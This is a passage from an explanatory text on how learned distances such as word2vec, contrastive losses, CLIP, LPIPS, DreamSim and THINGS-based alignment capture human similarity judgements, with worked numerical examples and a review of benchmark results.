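There is good evidence that people recognise closeness. *The distributional hypothesis* (Sahlgren, 2008) cites experiments in which people judged the similarity of words quickly, without asking what "similar" meant, and largely agreed with each other. But the agreement has limits. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) reports an average correlation of 0.67 between the annotators of SimLex-999, a widely used set of word pairs, even though they were told to consider only similarity of meaning. A model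 can learn only what people's answers have in common. And since similarity changes with context, the training examples have to come from contexts like the ones in which people will use the distance.

Asking people about every pair is slow, so most training relies on pairs produced for other reasons, such as neighbouring words in a book or a photograph and its caption. For text, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call this self-supervision in *Speech and Language Processing*, because ordinary writing supplies the right answers and nobody has to label anything. This approach assumes that items which occur together in such data are also close in the sense that people care about.

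Extending the examples to new items raises Goodman's problem about emeralds again. Infinitely many functions fit any finite set of pairs, including one that memorises the pairs and gives everything else a random vector. Whether f does better depends on the design of the network, on the training procedure and on whether new items vary in the same ways as the old ones. For example, a model trained only on daytime photos of bridges may fail on a photo of a bridge at night.

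Testing is the strongest part of the argument, because a test needs people's answers but no definition of closeness. However, reusing words from training can make the test too easy. Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, trained small neural networks to tell synonyms from antonyms using existing word vectors. With one older set of vectors, accuracy was 81% when words from the training pairs could reappear in the test pairs, and 65% when they could not. The test also has to measure the right relationship. Jurafsky and Martin point out that some sets of ratings measure similarity, as between a cup and a mug, while others measure relatedness, as between a cup and coffee.

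If all four steps hold, the result is a function that gives the answers people would give to one kind of question about one kind of item. That would be enough for someone who wants to find photographs of the same bridge. Training is unnecessary where a formula already works, as it does for the pilot's suitcases.

### Words that occur in similar places

The oldest source of examples is running text. In *Distributional Structure*, the linguist Zellig Harris (1954) argued that the more two words differ in meaning, the more the sentences around them tend to differ. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost the same surroundings, except in sentences such as one saying that an oculist is just an eye-doctor with a fancier name. "Lawyer" shares fewer of their surroundings, since it rarely appears in sentences about eye examinations. Linguists now call this link between use and meaning the distributional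 hypothesis. Harris notes that the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who suggested the oculist example, doubted that anyone could establish such a link.

Textbooks usually credit the hypothesis to the British linguist J. R. Firth as well, for his remark "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." But *What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022) shows that the two men meant different things by "context". Harris looked only at other words, while Firth included the people, objects and events around the speaker. Harris also knew that shared surroundings don't guarantee shared meaning. For example, someone can say "bumped into a pole" after a minor accident or after meeting a person from Poland.

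The simplest way to use the hypothesis is to count. Jurafsky and Martin give the number of times that three words occur near "pie", "data" and "computer" in Wikipedia:

| Word | Near "pie" | Near "data" | Near "computer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is a vector. The cosine similarity of "information" and "digital" is 0.996, and that of "information" and "cherry" is 0.018. Google distance depends on whether two words occur on the same page, but with these vectors two words can be close without ever occurring together, as long as they have the same neighbours. Sahlgren says the two methods capture different relations. "Hermetically" and "sealed" occur together, while "hungry" and "thirsty" can replace each other in "the wolf is hungry".

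In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues released word2vec, a program that learns short vectors instead of storing long rows of counts. In its skip-gram version, every word gets one vector w for its role as a target and another vector c for its role as a neighbour, all of them random at first. The program then moves through a text. At "tablespoon of apricot jam, a", with "apricot" as the target and a window of two words on each side, the real neighbours are "tablespoon", "of", "jam" and "a". For each real neighbour, the program also draws k noise words at random, such as "aardvark". It then adjusts the vectors to reduce

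L = −log σ(w · c) − the sum of log σ(−w · c′) over the k noise words c′,

where w · c is a dot product and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns it into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is small when real neighbours have high dot products with the target and noise words have low ones.

Each step moves the vector for "jam" towards the vector for "apricot" by adding a fraction η(1 − σ(w · c)) of the "apricot" vector to it, where η is a small step size. If the dot product w · c is 0 and η is 0.1, the fraction is 0.05. The vector for "apricot" also moves towards "jam". Since "peach" often occurs near "jam" too, "apricot" and "peach" end up near each other, even if no sentence mentions both.

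Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where this process stops. Suppose w and c occur together n times in the text and would do so m times by chance. The program then meets the pair n times as real neighbours and about k · m times as noise. If x is their dot product, the real cases push x up with a total strength of n · σ(−x), and the noise pushes it down with a strength of k · m · σ(x). The two balance when

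σ(x) / σ(−x) = n / (k · m).

The left side is equal to e^x, so

x = log(n / m) − log k.

The term log(n / m) is the pointwise mutual information of the two words, a measure of association that linguists had used for decades. Suppose a text contains a million pairs of neighbours. "Apricot" is the target in 100 of them and "jam" is the neighbour in 1,000, so by chance they would occur together 0.1 times. If they actually occur together 20 times, that is 200 times as often as expected by chance, and the mutual information is log 200 = 5.3. With five noise words for each real one, the dot product should settle at 5.3 − log 5 = 3.7.

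The result is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions for every dot product to vary independently, so real word2vec vectors approximate it. It also describes the dot product between a word and its neighbour, while people who use word2vec compare two target words. Levy and Goldberg say they know of no formal proof that training gives similar words high dot products with each other.

They also built word vectors without training. They computed the mutual information directly from counts, subtracted log k, replaced negative values with zero and used the rows of the resulting table as the vectors. These vectors did better than word2vec on two word-similarity tests and on one of two analogy tests. So for words, much of the information about similarity was already in the counts, which depend on which words someone chose to treat as neighbours.

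Even the width of the window affects which words end up close together. With two words on each side, the nearest words to "Hogwarts", the school in the Harry Potter books, were other fictional schools, such as Sunnydale. With five words on each side, they were "Dumbledore", "Malfoy" and other words from the same books. An engineer who sets the width is therefore choosing whether closeness reflects the kind of thing a word refers to or the topic it belongs to.

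Word2vec has no vector for a word that was missing from its training text. An extension called fastText learns vectors for pieces of words, so it can represent an unfamiliar word as the sum of its pieces' vectors. Nearly every sentence or photograph is new, so for these f has to be a network that computes a vector from the item itself.

### Labelled pairs and triplets

If people have labelled a collection of photographs, engineers can treat any two photographs with the same label as a positive pair. A common method, the triplet loss, uses three items at a time: an anchor a, a positive p that belongs with it and a negative n that does not. The loss is

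L = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m),

where d is the distance between embeddings and m is a margin that the engineer sets. Suppose the anchor is the bridge in sunshine, the positive is the bridge in fog and the negative is a dog. If the distances are 0.9 to the foggy bridge and 0.7 to the dog, and the margin is 0.2, the loss is 0.4. Training then pulls the bridges together and pushes the dog away. At distances of 0.4 and 0.8 the loss is zero, and this triplet has no further effect.

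A triplet therefore requires only that one distance exceed another by the margin, so people can supply examples by stating preferences instead of numbers. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces* (2017) describes a program with a similar rule for words, which moves the vectors of a synonym pair only when a negative example is closer than the synonym.

Labels can be too coarse to express what people mean by similarity. If the target distance is 0 for photographs with the same label and 1 for all others, a network is trained to place a cat as far from a dog as from an aeroplane. *Learning to hash with semantic similarity metrics and empirical KL divergence* (Arponen and Bishop, 2020) replaced these targets with distances between the labels in WordNet. The network was trained so that the distances between photographs, after rescaling, matched the distances between their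 labels. The hand-written distance between words thus supplied the training examples, and the network extended it to images, which WordNet doesn't cover.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, the benefit was modest. Arponen and Bishop used a score that gives partial credit when a search returns a related class. Training on WordNet distances alone scored 0.866, and training on plain class labels scored within a thousandth of that. Combining the two, and adding a term that spread out the vectors, raised the score to 0.892. Plain labels may do well because cats look more like dogs than like aeroplanes, so a network tends to place cats closer to dogs even though the labels don't encode that similarity.

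Arponen and Bishop also warn about a common test of such networks, in which the network only has to find photographs of the same class. A network can score very well on this test by giving each class its own code and ignoring everything else, but it will do badly on classes that weren't in its training data. To check for this, they trained a network on 1,000 classes of photographs and tested it on thousands of others.

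### Contrastive training

Triplets compare one negative at a time. Contrastive training compares many, and the usual loss, called InfoNCE, treats the comparison as a multiple-choice question. Given an item x, its positive y and several negatives, the loss is

L = −log [ e^(s(x, y)/τ) / (e^(s(x, y)/τ) + the sum of e^(s(x, z)/τ) over the negatives z) ],

where s is cosine similarity and τ, the temperature, is a number that the engineer chooses or the program learns. The fraction in brackets is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer.

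Suppose the similarity is 0.8 to the positive and 0.5 and 0.1 to two negatives. At a temperature of 0.1 we divide these numbers by 0.1 and take exponentials, which gives e^8 = 2,981, e^5 = 148 and e^1 = 2.7. The probability of the positive is 2,981 / 3,132 = 0.95, and the loss is −log 0.95 = 0.05. At a temperature of 0.5, the same similarities give very different results:

| | Similarity | Probability at temperature 0.1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
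|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| Nearer negative | 0.5 | 0.047 | 0.31 |
| Farther negative | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.14 |
| Loss | | 0.05 | 0.59 |

The higher temperature leaves a larger loss, so training keeps adjusting items that are already in the right order. Temperature also affects how hard training pushes each negative away, because the push is proportional to the negative's probability. Training pushes the nearer negative about 55 times as hard as the farther one at a temperature of 0.1, but only 2.2 times as hard at 0.5. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the items the model is most likely to confuse with the positive.

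For photographs without labels, engineers often make a positive pair by taking two random crops of the same picture. This handles the shifted stripes, where L2 distance and structural similarity failed. The original row and the shifted row are both crops of a longer striped row, so training moves their embeddings closer together. If the engineer also changes the colours of the crops at random, the model learns to ignore colour. That would help it recognise a bridge at sunset, but not tell a ripe tomato from a green one.

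The negatives are usually other items drawn at random, and some of them may be close in meaning to the anchor. *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (Wang and Isola, 2020) mentions training with 65,536 negatives. If one photograph in 10,000 shows the same bridge as the anchor, we would expect six or seven of the negatives to show it too. Training would push them away from the anchor, because this kind of training counts two photographs as the same only if they come from one original picture.

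### What the contrastive loss rewards

Wang and Isola explain the effect of this loss with two quantities. Both assume that every embedding has length one, so that all embeddings lie on a sphere. Alignment measures how close positive pairs are, and uniformity measures how evenly the embeddings spread over the sphere. In one version, they are

- alignment = the average of ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² over positive pairs,
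- uniformity = the log of the average of e^(−2‖f(x) − f(y)‖²) over random pairs.

Lower is better for both alignment and uniformity. Alignment alone would be useless, because a model could make it perfect by giving every item the same vector. Uniformity rules this out. On a circle (a sphere in two dimensions), uniformity is 0 if all the items sit at one point, −0.69 if they are split equally between two opposite points, and −1.35 if they are split equally among four evenly spaced points. A plain average of the dot products couldn't distinguish the two-point arrangement from the four-point one, because it is zero for both.

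Wang and Isola prove that as the number of negatives grows, the InfoNCE loss, after subtracting a constant, approaches the sum of two terms. The first is smallest exactly when both members of every positive pair have the same embedding. The second is smallest when the embeddings cover the sphere evenly, if any function f can achieve that. With a finite set of photographs and their crops, no function can achieve both perfectly, because putting all the crops of each photograph at one point leaves gaps between the points.

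They also tested this by training a contrastive network to place small photographs on a circle and comparing it with an untrained network and one trained on class labels. The contrastive network spread the photographs most evenly while keeping positive pairs close. When they trained networks directly on alignment and uniformity instead of the contrastive loss, the embeddings worked as well or better in later tasks.

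Uniformity treats every two items alike, so it contains no information about meaning. The model learns which items belong together only from the positive pairs, through alignment. Training makes f ignore whatever varies within those pairs, such as position when each pair is two crops of the same image. The loss constrains the distances between unrelated groups much less, and training may not fix them at all.

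### Images and captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, applies contrastive training to images and text. One network turns an image into a vector, and another turns a text into a vector of the same length. OpenAI collected 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. Each training step took 32,768 of these pairs and computed the cosine similarity of every image with every text, which gives more than a billion numbers. The InfoNCE loss then measures how well these similarities pick out the right text for each image and the right image for each text.

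Training treats an image and a text as the same if somebody published them together. These pairs are a useful guide to what people find worth mentioning. Few captions describe the texture of the paper in an ink print, so training does little to make the embedding record it, although texture dominated the compression distance between the two prints. Captions also connect pictures that share few pixels. If people describe both a photograph and a pencil sketch as "a wooden chair", training pulls both towards similar texts and therefore towards each other.

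But people write captions for many purposes. Someone may give a photograph of the bridge in sunshine and one of a dog the same caption, "Our holiday in July". That caption groups the bridge with the dog rather than with the same bridge in fog. Short captions cause another problem. If two pictures in the same training step are both captioned "a dog", each caption counts as a wrong answer for the other picture, even though it fits.

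Arponen and Bishop used captions differently. They embedded the captions of a large set of web images with BERT and used the distances between these embeddings as targets for the distances between the images. One learned distance defines another, so the image model also learns any errors in BERT's caption embeddings.

### Embeddings that take instructions

Many current text embedding models start from a language model that has already learned to predict text. Such a model computes a vector for each word or piece of a word, taking into account the text before it. Engineers often use the last of these vectors as the embedding, because it can reflect the whole text. They then train the model further on pairs of texts.

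The pairs increasingly come from other models. *Bag of concepts can enhance other text representations for medical systematic review* (2026) describes two recent families of models. The developers of Qwen3-Embedding fine-tuned it on examples written by Qwen3 language models, and Jina AI trained its Embeddings v5 partly by having it imitate larger embedding models and partly by contrastive training for particular tasks. People still choose the tasks and the models that supply the examples, but they may never see most of the pairs.

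A typical training pair for a search engine is a question and a passage that answers it. *Compass-Embedding v4* (2026), which presents a model for online shops, gives the example of a request to explain gravity and a short passage on how gravity attracts bodies to each other. These texts belong together for someone who is searching, though they differ in meaning. Training on such pairs can also bring different questions close together. If "Who designed the bridge?" and "When did the bridge open?" are each at a distance of 0.2 from a passage that answers both, they are at most 0.4 apart by the triangle inequality, even though their answers differ.

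Engineers put an instruction before the text so that one model can serve several purposes. *ULME* (2026) uses a one-line instruction that names the type of text and the property the embedding should capture. A user could ask for the topic of a film review or for whether the reviewer liked the film, and the two instructions would produce different vectors. This is close to what Goodman demanded, since the user has to say which kind of similarity matters before the model compares anything.

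However, the instruction has an effect only because the model has learned from pairs how to respond to it. *SEA-LION-Embedding* (2026), which covers Southeast Asian languages, uses the instruction "Retrieve semantically similar text" both for rating sentence similarity and for deciding whether two texts match. This instruction contains the undefined term itself. It works as a cue for a kind of training example, so a model trained on different examples could respond to the same words differently. *Embedding-based In-Context Prompt Training for Enhancing LLMs as Text Encoders* (2026) also tests models that receive one to eight example pairs for each task, so users can show what they mean by "similar" instead of describing it.

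Instructions can also make a comparison depend on which text is the query. *Compass-Embedding v4* puts the search instruction before the query only, so that an engineer can compute all the document embeddings once and reuse them for many tasks. If two texts swap roles, each gets a new vector, so the score between them can change even though the distance between vectors is symmetric. For tasks that treat both texts alike, *Embedding-based In-Context Prompt Training* puts the instruction before both.

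### Opposites and the choice of pairs

Opposites show most clearly how much depends on the choice of pairs. "The hotel was cheap" and "The hotel was expensive" have different meanings, but the two adjectives fit into the same sentences. *Computing Lexical Contrast* (2013) used a large collection of British English to measure how similar the contexts of paired words are, for 1,358 pairs each of opposites, synonyms and random words. The average similarity was 0.064 for opposites, 0.056 for synonyms and 0.036 for random pairs, so by Harris's standard opposites are on average slightly closer than synonyms. The scores varied widely within each group, so a pair's score isn't enough to tell whether the words are synonyms or opposites.

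Sahlgren doesn't regard this as an error. According to the distributional hypothesis, differences in meaning go with differences in use, but the hypothesis doesn't specify which kind of difference in meaning. "Cheap" and "expensive" should be close if we want to know what a text is about, because both are about price, but far apart if we want to book a hotel.

Mrkšić and colleagues made this choice explicit. They started from existing word vectors and added 31,828 pairs of synonyms and 12,802 pairs of antonyms from dictionaries and similar sources. Their program pulls synonyms together, pushes antonyms apart until their vectors are at least at right angles, and tries to keep other nearby words as close as they were. It takes less than two minutes on a laptop. The nearest neighbours of two words changed as follows:

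| Word | Nearest neighbours before | Nearest neighbours after |
|---|---|---|
| expensive | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive | costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford |
| east | west, north, south, southeast, northeast | eastward, eastern, easterly |

The two lists of pairs were the only information added to the original vectors, with no new text, and they were enough to remove "inexpensive" from the neighbours of "expensive". The effect also spread beyond the lists, since five of eight badly misjudged pairs that the method corrected were on neither list.

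One correction made the vectors fit the SimLex-999 annotators' ratings better by moving "sunrise" and "sunset" apart. The annotators had rated the two words much less similar than the original vectors implied. But students in a study by Medin and colleagues rated the same words much more similar when they also saw "sunbeam", so the new vectors would fit those ratings less well.

Mrkšić and colleagues also adapted the vectors for a program that takes requests for restaurants. They treated all the possible answers to one question as antonyms, so "Chinese" and "Indian" became opposites, just like "cheap" and "expensive". "Chinese" and "Indian" aren't antonyms in the ordinary sense, but a customer who asks for Indian food doesn't want a Chinese restaurant. The same pairs would be a mistake for someone sorting cookbooks. The program's score for following requests rose from 72.5 with the original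 vectors to 73.4 with the adapted ones.

Larger models haven't removed the need to choose. Luisto compared synonyms and antonyms in several sets of embeddings, from word2vec to OpenAI's text-embedding-3, and found that the cosine similarities of the two groups looked much alike. But a small neural network could use the vectors from text-embedding-3-large to tell synonyms from antonyms with 85% accuracy, even for words it had not trained on. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) reports that the internal activations of language models also encode antonymy in ways that cosine similarity doesn't reveal. A model can therefore represent a difference in meaning without giving it much weight in the distance.

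Whole sentences have the same problem. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" get embeddings with high cosine similarity. To change this, the researchers trained embedding models on groups of three sentences, written by a large language model to show which differences should count. The models became more sensitive to negation, although those based on language models lost some accuracy on other tests. "The drug is now safe" and "The drug is not safe" would make a good positive pair for a librarian who wants every report on the drug's safety, but a doctor who wants to know which reports agree would need them as a negative pair.

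## How closely do learned distances match human judgement?

The librarian and the doctor need different training pairs, but both could check the resulting distances by asking people to judge items the model has not seen and counting how often the distances match those judgements. Researchers have run such checks on small image patches, whole images and sentences.

### Patches of 64 by 64 pixels

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, introduced LPIPS, the learned distance that Severo and colleagues later compared with their own formula. To test LPIPS, Zhang's team collected about 484,000 judgements from people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In each forced-choice test, a person saw a patch of a photograph and two altered copies, and chose the copy closer to the original. Each choice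 took about three seconds.

Some of the alterations were artificial, such as noise, blur and small shifts. Others came from real programs that enlarge pictures, sharpen blurred video, colour black-and-white photographs or create extra video frames. Zhang and colleagues used small patches partly because people may each compare whole pictures in a different respect.

LPIPS passes both patches through an image classifier and compares the numbers that its layers compute along the way. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every position in a grid over the patch. LPIPS scales each list to length one and then computes

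d(x, x′) = the sum over layers l of (1/Nₗ) · the sum over positions p of ‖aₗ ⊙ (yₗₚ − y′ₗₚ)‖².

Here yₗₚ and y′ₗₚ are the lists for the two patches at position p of layer l, and Nₗ is the number of positions. The list aₗ holds a weight for each entry, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. If every weight is 1, each squared length is twice the cosine distance between the two lists, so LPIPS can violate the triangle inequality too.

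Five people judged each test example, and they often disagreed. If four of the five chose the left copy, a measure that picks the left copy scores 80% on that example. A randomly chosen person would pick the left copy with probability 0.8, for an expected score of 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. This expected human score averaged 73.9% over all the test sets, while guessing would score 50%.

The human score isn't an upper limit, because a formula that always sided with the majority would beat it. If people split in the same proportion on every example, a human score of 73.9% would mean that about 85% of them took the majority side. A perfect formula would then score 85%, and somewhat less if the splits varied. The main results were:

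| Measure | Artificial alterations | Real programs | All six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 82.6% | 69.5% | 73.9% |
| L2 distance | 68.9% | 60.3% | 63.2% |
| Structural similarity | 69.7% | 59.8% | 63.1% |
| Untrained network | 70.6% | 61.1% | 64.3% |
| AlexNet, trained only to classify | 76.8% | 65.0% | 68.9% |
| AlexNet, 1,152 weights adjusted | 78.7% | 65.3% | 69.8% |
| AlexNet, whole network retrained | 80.6% | 64.3% | 69.7% |

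Two other classification networks, SqueezeNet and VGG, scored 68.6% and 67.0%. Neither they nor AlexNet had been trained on similarity judgements, yet all three matched people better than L2 or structural similarity did. The gain is moderate, since L2 already closes more than half of the gap between guessing and the human score, while AlexNet closes about four fifths of it.

The untrained network scored only 1.1 points more than L2, so the network's design explains little of the gain. Training matters, but it doesn't require labels. A network trained to put shuffled pieces of pictures back in order scored 68.1%, about the same as the classifiers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that perceptual similarity follows from learning to predict important structure in the world, rather than being a special ability.

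They also trained LPIPS on people's choices about the artificial alterations, either by adjusting only the weights aₗ or by retraining the whole network. Full retraining gave AlexNet its best score on artificial alterations, only two points below the human score. On the output of real programs, however, all three networks did worse with full retraining than with adjusted weights, and AlexNet did slightly worse than it had without any training on human choices. One likely explanation is that the retrained network learned what the artificial alterations looked like rather than what makes patches look similar. The differences are small, at most one percentage point, but they show that a model can come closer to people's answers on one set of items without improving on another.

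People in a forced-choice test can decide what to compare. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with a question that has a right answer. People saw two patches, one after the other, and said whether they were the same. Measures that did well on one test also did well on the other, with a correlation of 0.93.

### Whole pictures

LPIPS compares patches, so its scores depend little on what a picture shows. In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) tested similarity between whole pictures. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 100,000 sets of three pictures. The pictures in each set came from the same request, such as one for a certain kind of flower, but differed in pose, viewpoint, colour, layout or the number of objects. The researchers asked people to select whether "Image A or B is more similar to the Reference", without saying in what respect.

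Fu and colleagues wanted judgements that people make instantly and share, so they kept only sets on which everyone agreed. They dropped 18,904 sets because of disagreement after just two people had judged each one. After ten rounds, 20,019 sets were left, with an average of seven matching votes each. They used about 16,000 of these for training and 2,120 for the final test.

Existing measures varied widely on the test sets. Peak signal-to-noise ratio, which ranks altered pictures exactly as L2 does, scored 57.1%, and structural similarity scored 57.3%. LPIPS scored 70.7% and CLIP scored up to 83.1%. DINO, a network trained on pictures without labels or captions, scored 90.1%. Fu and colleagues built DreamSim by joining the embeddings of DINO and two CLIP-style models end to end, then training them on people's choices with a triplet loss. This raised the score to 96.2% while adjusting fewer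 than 1% of the parameters.

This score can't be compared with the 68.9% that AlexNet got on patches, because Fu and colleagues removed the hard cases. If 95% of people would prefer picture A, seven people will all agree about 70% of the time. If only 80% would prefer it, all seven will agree about 21% of the time. The filter therefore favours sets with an obvious answer, and humans score 100% on the remaining sets by construction. In the forced-choice tests of *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, DreamSim's lead over LPIPS was 3 points instead of 25.

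DreamSim carries over to some real pictures. Fu and colleagues searched a collection of sketches, cartoons and other renditions with five measures and asked people which result was most similar to the query. People chose DreamSim's result 36.8% of the time, compared with 28.7% for OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and 19.5% for DINO.

Training on these judgements improved agreement with people on Zhang and colleagues' patches but reduced it on THINGS, a dataset in which people compare different kinds of object. Fu and colleagues suggest that people's quick judgements depend more on appearance than on category, but this can't be concluded from their data, because the three pictures in each set had the same category and so category couldn't affect anyone's answer. A simpler explanation is that the training rewarded the model for using pose, colour and layout, which are of little use for comparing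 different kinds of object, such as deciding whether a lizard is more like a fish or a fern.

### The odd one out

THINGS comes closer to measuring semantic closeness. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*, Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) showed people photographs of three objects and asked which was the most different. They collected 4.70 million answers from 12,340 people about 1,854 objects, using one photograph of each object. Asking about every possible set of three would take 1.06 billion answers.

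When someone picks the odd one out of three objects, they also imply that the other two belong together. The third object acts as the context, much as "sunbeam" did for "sunrise" and "sunset". By averaging over many third objects, researchers can estimate how similar two objects are in general, or at least among these 1,854 objects.

Hebart and colleagues fitted a vector to each object using only these answers, without looking at any pixels. If xᵢ, xⱼ and xₖ are the vectors of three objects, the model gives the probability that people will put i and j together as

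P(i, j) = e^(xᵢ·xⱼ) / (e^(xᵢ·xⱼ) + e^(xᵢ·xₖ) + e^(xⱼ·xₖ)).

The final vectors had 66 dimensions, most of which a person could name, such as "colourful" or "animal-related". Using these vectors, the model correctly predicted 64.1% of new answers, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

The best possible score is not much higher. To estimate it, Hebart and colleagues gave the same 1,000 sets to many people and measured what share of them chose the most common answer. The average was about 68%. This is the noise ceiling, the highest score possible for a model that gives one answer per set. A model with a fixed vector for each object therefore comes within about four points of the ceiling. However, the test can't show whether people's judgements obey the metric axioms, because people never judge how similar a is to b separately from how similar b is to a.

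When the same person saw the same set again, they gave the same answer 86.3% of the time. This figure may be too high, since the set came back after only 16 to 20 others and people may have remembered their answer. But the gap between 68% and 86% suggests that some of the disagreement comes from consistent differences between people rather than noise. A single distance has to average over those differences.

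### From breeds of dog to living things

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues used THINGS to look for systematic errors in vision models (*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, *Nature*, 2025). They argue that the models capture similarities between closely related things, such as breeds of dog, but do badly on broad relations like the one between dogs and fish, which are both animals but look very different. One classifier placed pictures of lizards close to pictures of some plants and fruits with a similar texture, colour or background.

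To correct this, they started with SigLIP, a model trained on images and captions. They left its network unchanged but replaced each embedding x with Wx + b, choosing the matrix W and the vector b so that the new embeddings predicted people's answers on THINGS. The adjusted model predicted 61.7% of held-out answers correctly, compared with a noise ceiling they estimated at 66.7%.

They then used the adjusted model as a teacher to extend people's judgements, which covered photographs of only 1,854 objects, to about 1.3 million photographs. They sorted these photographs into 500 groups by the adjusted model's embeddings and drew ten million sets of three, each with two photographs from one group and one from another. The teacher estimated how likely people would be to pick each photograph as the odd one out, and other vision models learned to reproduce these probabilities.

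For a new test, called Levels, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected odd-one-out answers from 473 people. In the coarse sets, all three pictures came from very different categories. In the fine sets, all three came from the same category. In the boundary sets, two pictures came from one category and the third from another. The ranges below cover the different vision models:

| Kind of set | Human score | Models before alignment | Models after alignment |
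|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 61.9% | 36.1% to 57.4% | 65.7% to 68.6% |
| Fine | 65.9% | 46.0% to 62.9% | 58.9% to 62.9% |
| Boundary | 89.2% | 70.4% to 93.7% | up to 93.2% |

Before alignment, the worst model was barely better than guessing on the coarse sets, where alignment helped most. The best model scored 62.9% on the fine sets both before and after alignment. The boundary sets were easy for models trained to classify pictures, since classification is almost the same task.

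The aligned models beat the human score on the coarse sets, but this doesn't mean that they understand human judgement better than humans do. The study's preprint, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), explains that the researchers calculated the human score by holding out one person at a time and checking that person's answer against the majority of the others. If four of five people choose the lizard, each of those four agrees with the majority of the others and the fifth does not, so the human score is 80%. A model that picks the lizard scores 100%, because the researchers compare it only with the majority answer. A model can therefore exceed the human score on Levels, unlike the ceiling on THINGS, just by giving typical answers.

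Other results suggest that the models did more than memorise answers. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared each model's uncertainty about a set with how long people took to answer. On the coarse sets, the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.18 before alignment and about 0.5 afterwards, so the aligned models tended to be less certain where people were slower. Alignment also improved performance on a different task, recognising a category from a single labelled example, in 32 of 40 comparisons.

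Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two general-purpose models that accept images, did about as well on Levels as the better vision models did before alignment, or slightly better. They did clearly worse than the aligned models. Newer general-purpose models may have caught up, since GPT-5.4 has overtaken DreamSim on other tests.

### Sentences

For text, the usual test is semantic textual similarity (STS). Several people rate how close two sentences are in meaning, typically from 0 (unrelated) to 5 (equivalent), and their average rating becomes the pair's reference score. A model computes an embedding for each sentence and the cosine similarity between the two embeddings.

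Researchers then compare the order of the model's scores with the order of the ratings, using Spearman's rank correlation. With n pairs and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 · (the sum of D²) / (n(n² − 1)),

where D is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Suppose people rate five pairs of sentences at 5, 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the model gives them cosine similarities of 0.95, 0.80, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.65. The ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for people and 1, 3, 2, 5, 4 for the model. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, which researchers usually report as 80.

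A rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores. If the model gave all five pairs similarities between 0.91 and 0.95 in the same order as before, ρ would still be 0.8. A high correlation therefore doesn't provide a threshold above which two sentences mean the same thing. Someone who needs a threshold, for instance to remove duplicate questions from a forum, has to find it separately for each model.

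Ai (2026), in *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, used STS to test how much the choice of formula matters once a model has produced the vectors. The denominator of cosine similarity is the largest dot product that two vectors of those lengths could have. Ai divides by a smaller number. For vectors u and v with a positive dot product, the new score is

recos(u, v) = (u · v) / (u↑ · v↑),

where the arrows mean that we first sort the entries of each vector from smallest to largest. Cosine similarity is 1 only if one vector is a positive multiple of the other. The new score is 1 whenever the entries of both vectors have the same order.

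Ai explains the idea with experts who score four candidates. The first gives (1, 5.5, 2, 4). The second gives (1, 8.5, 2, 4), which ranks the candidates in the same order, and the third gives (2, 5.5, 1, 4), which swaps the two weakest. The first expert's scores have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with each of the other two sets, so cosine similarity can't be used to tell which expert agrees with the first on the ranking. The new score is 1 for the second expert and 0.98 for the third.

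Ai compared the formulas on eleven models and seven sets of sentence pairs. These are some of the average rank correlations:

| Model | Cosine similarity | New formula |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 61.43 | 61.80 |
| Word2vec | 64.91 | 64.93 |
| CLIP | 67.61 | 68.57 |
| E5 | 70.07 | 70.18 |
| BERT | 75.52 | 75.65 |
| GTE | 81.41 | 81.51 |

The new formula did better in 71 of the 77 combinations of model and dataset, but by an average of only 0.29 points. The largest average gain for any model was 0.96 points, for CLIP. Replacing GloVe, an early set of word vectors, with GTE, a more recent embedding model, added 20 points under either formula. Most of the agreement with people therefore comes from the vectors. The choice between cosine similarity and L2 distance matters even less if all vectors have length one, because both then rank any list of pairs in the same order.

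In this comparison, the BGE model averaged only 48.31 with cosine similarity, far below the much older word2vec, which may point to an error in how Ai ran it. The new formula also depends on the choice of axes. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and a new score of 1. Rotating both by about 27 degrees gives (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The angle between them hasn't changed, so their cosine similarity is still 0.8, but their new score drops to 0.8. Ai acknowledges that it isn't clear what the order of the entries means in a real embedding.

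An STS score is also a poor predictor of how well an embedding works for other uses. The 2022 Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) combines STS with seven other kinds of task, including search, clustering and classification. A multilingual successor from 2025 covers more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages. A model's average on these benchmarks measures general usefulness more than agreement with people about meaning. Search tasks, for example, reward a model for placing questions near their answers. A model with a good average can still fail on some very simple queries.

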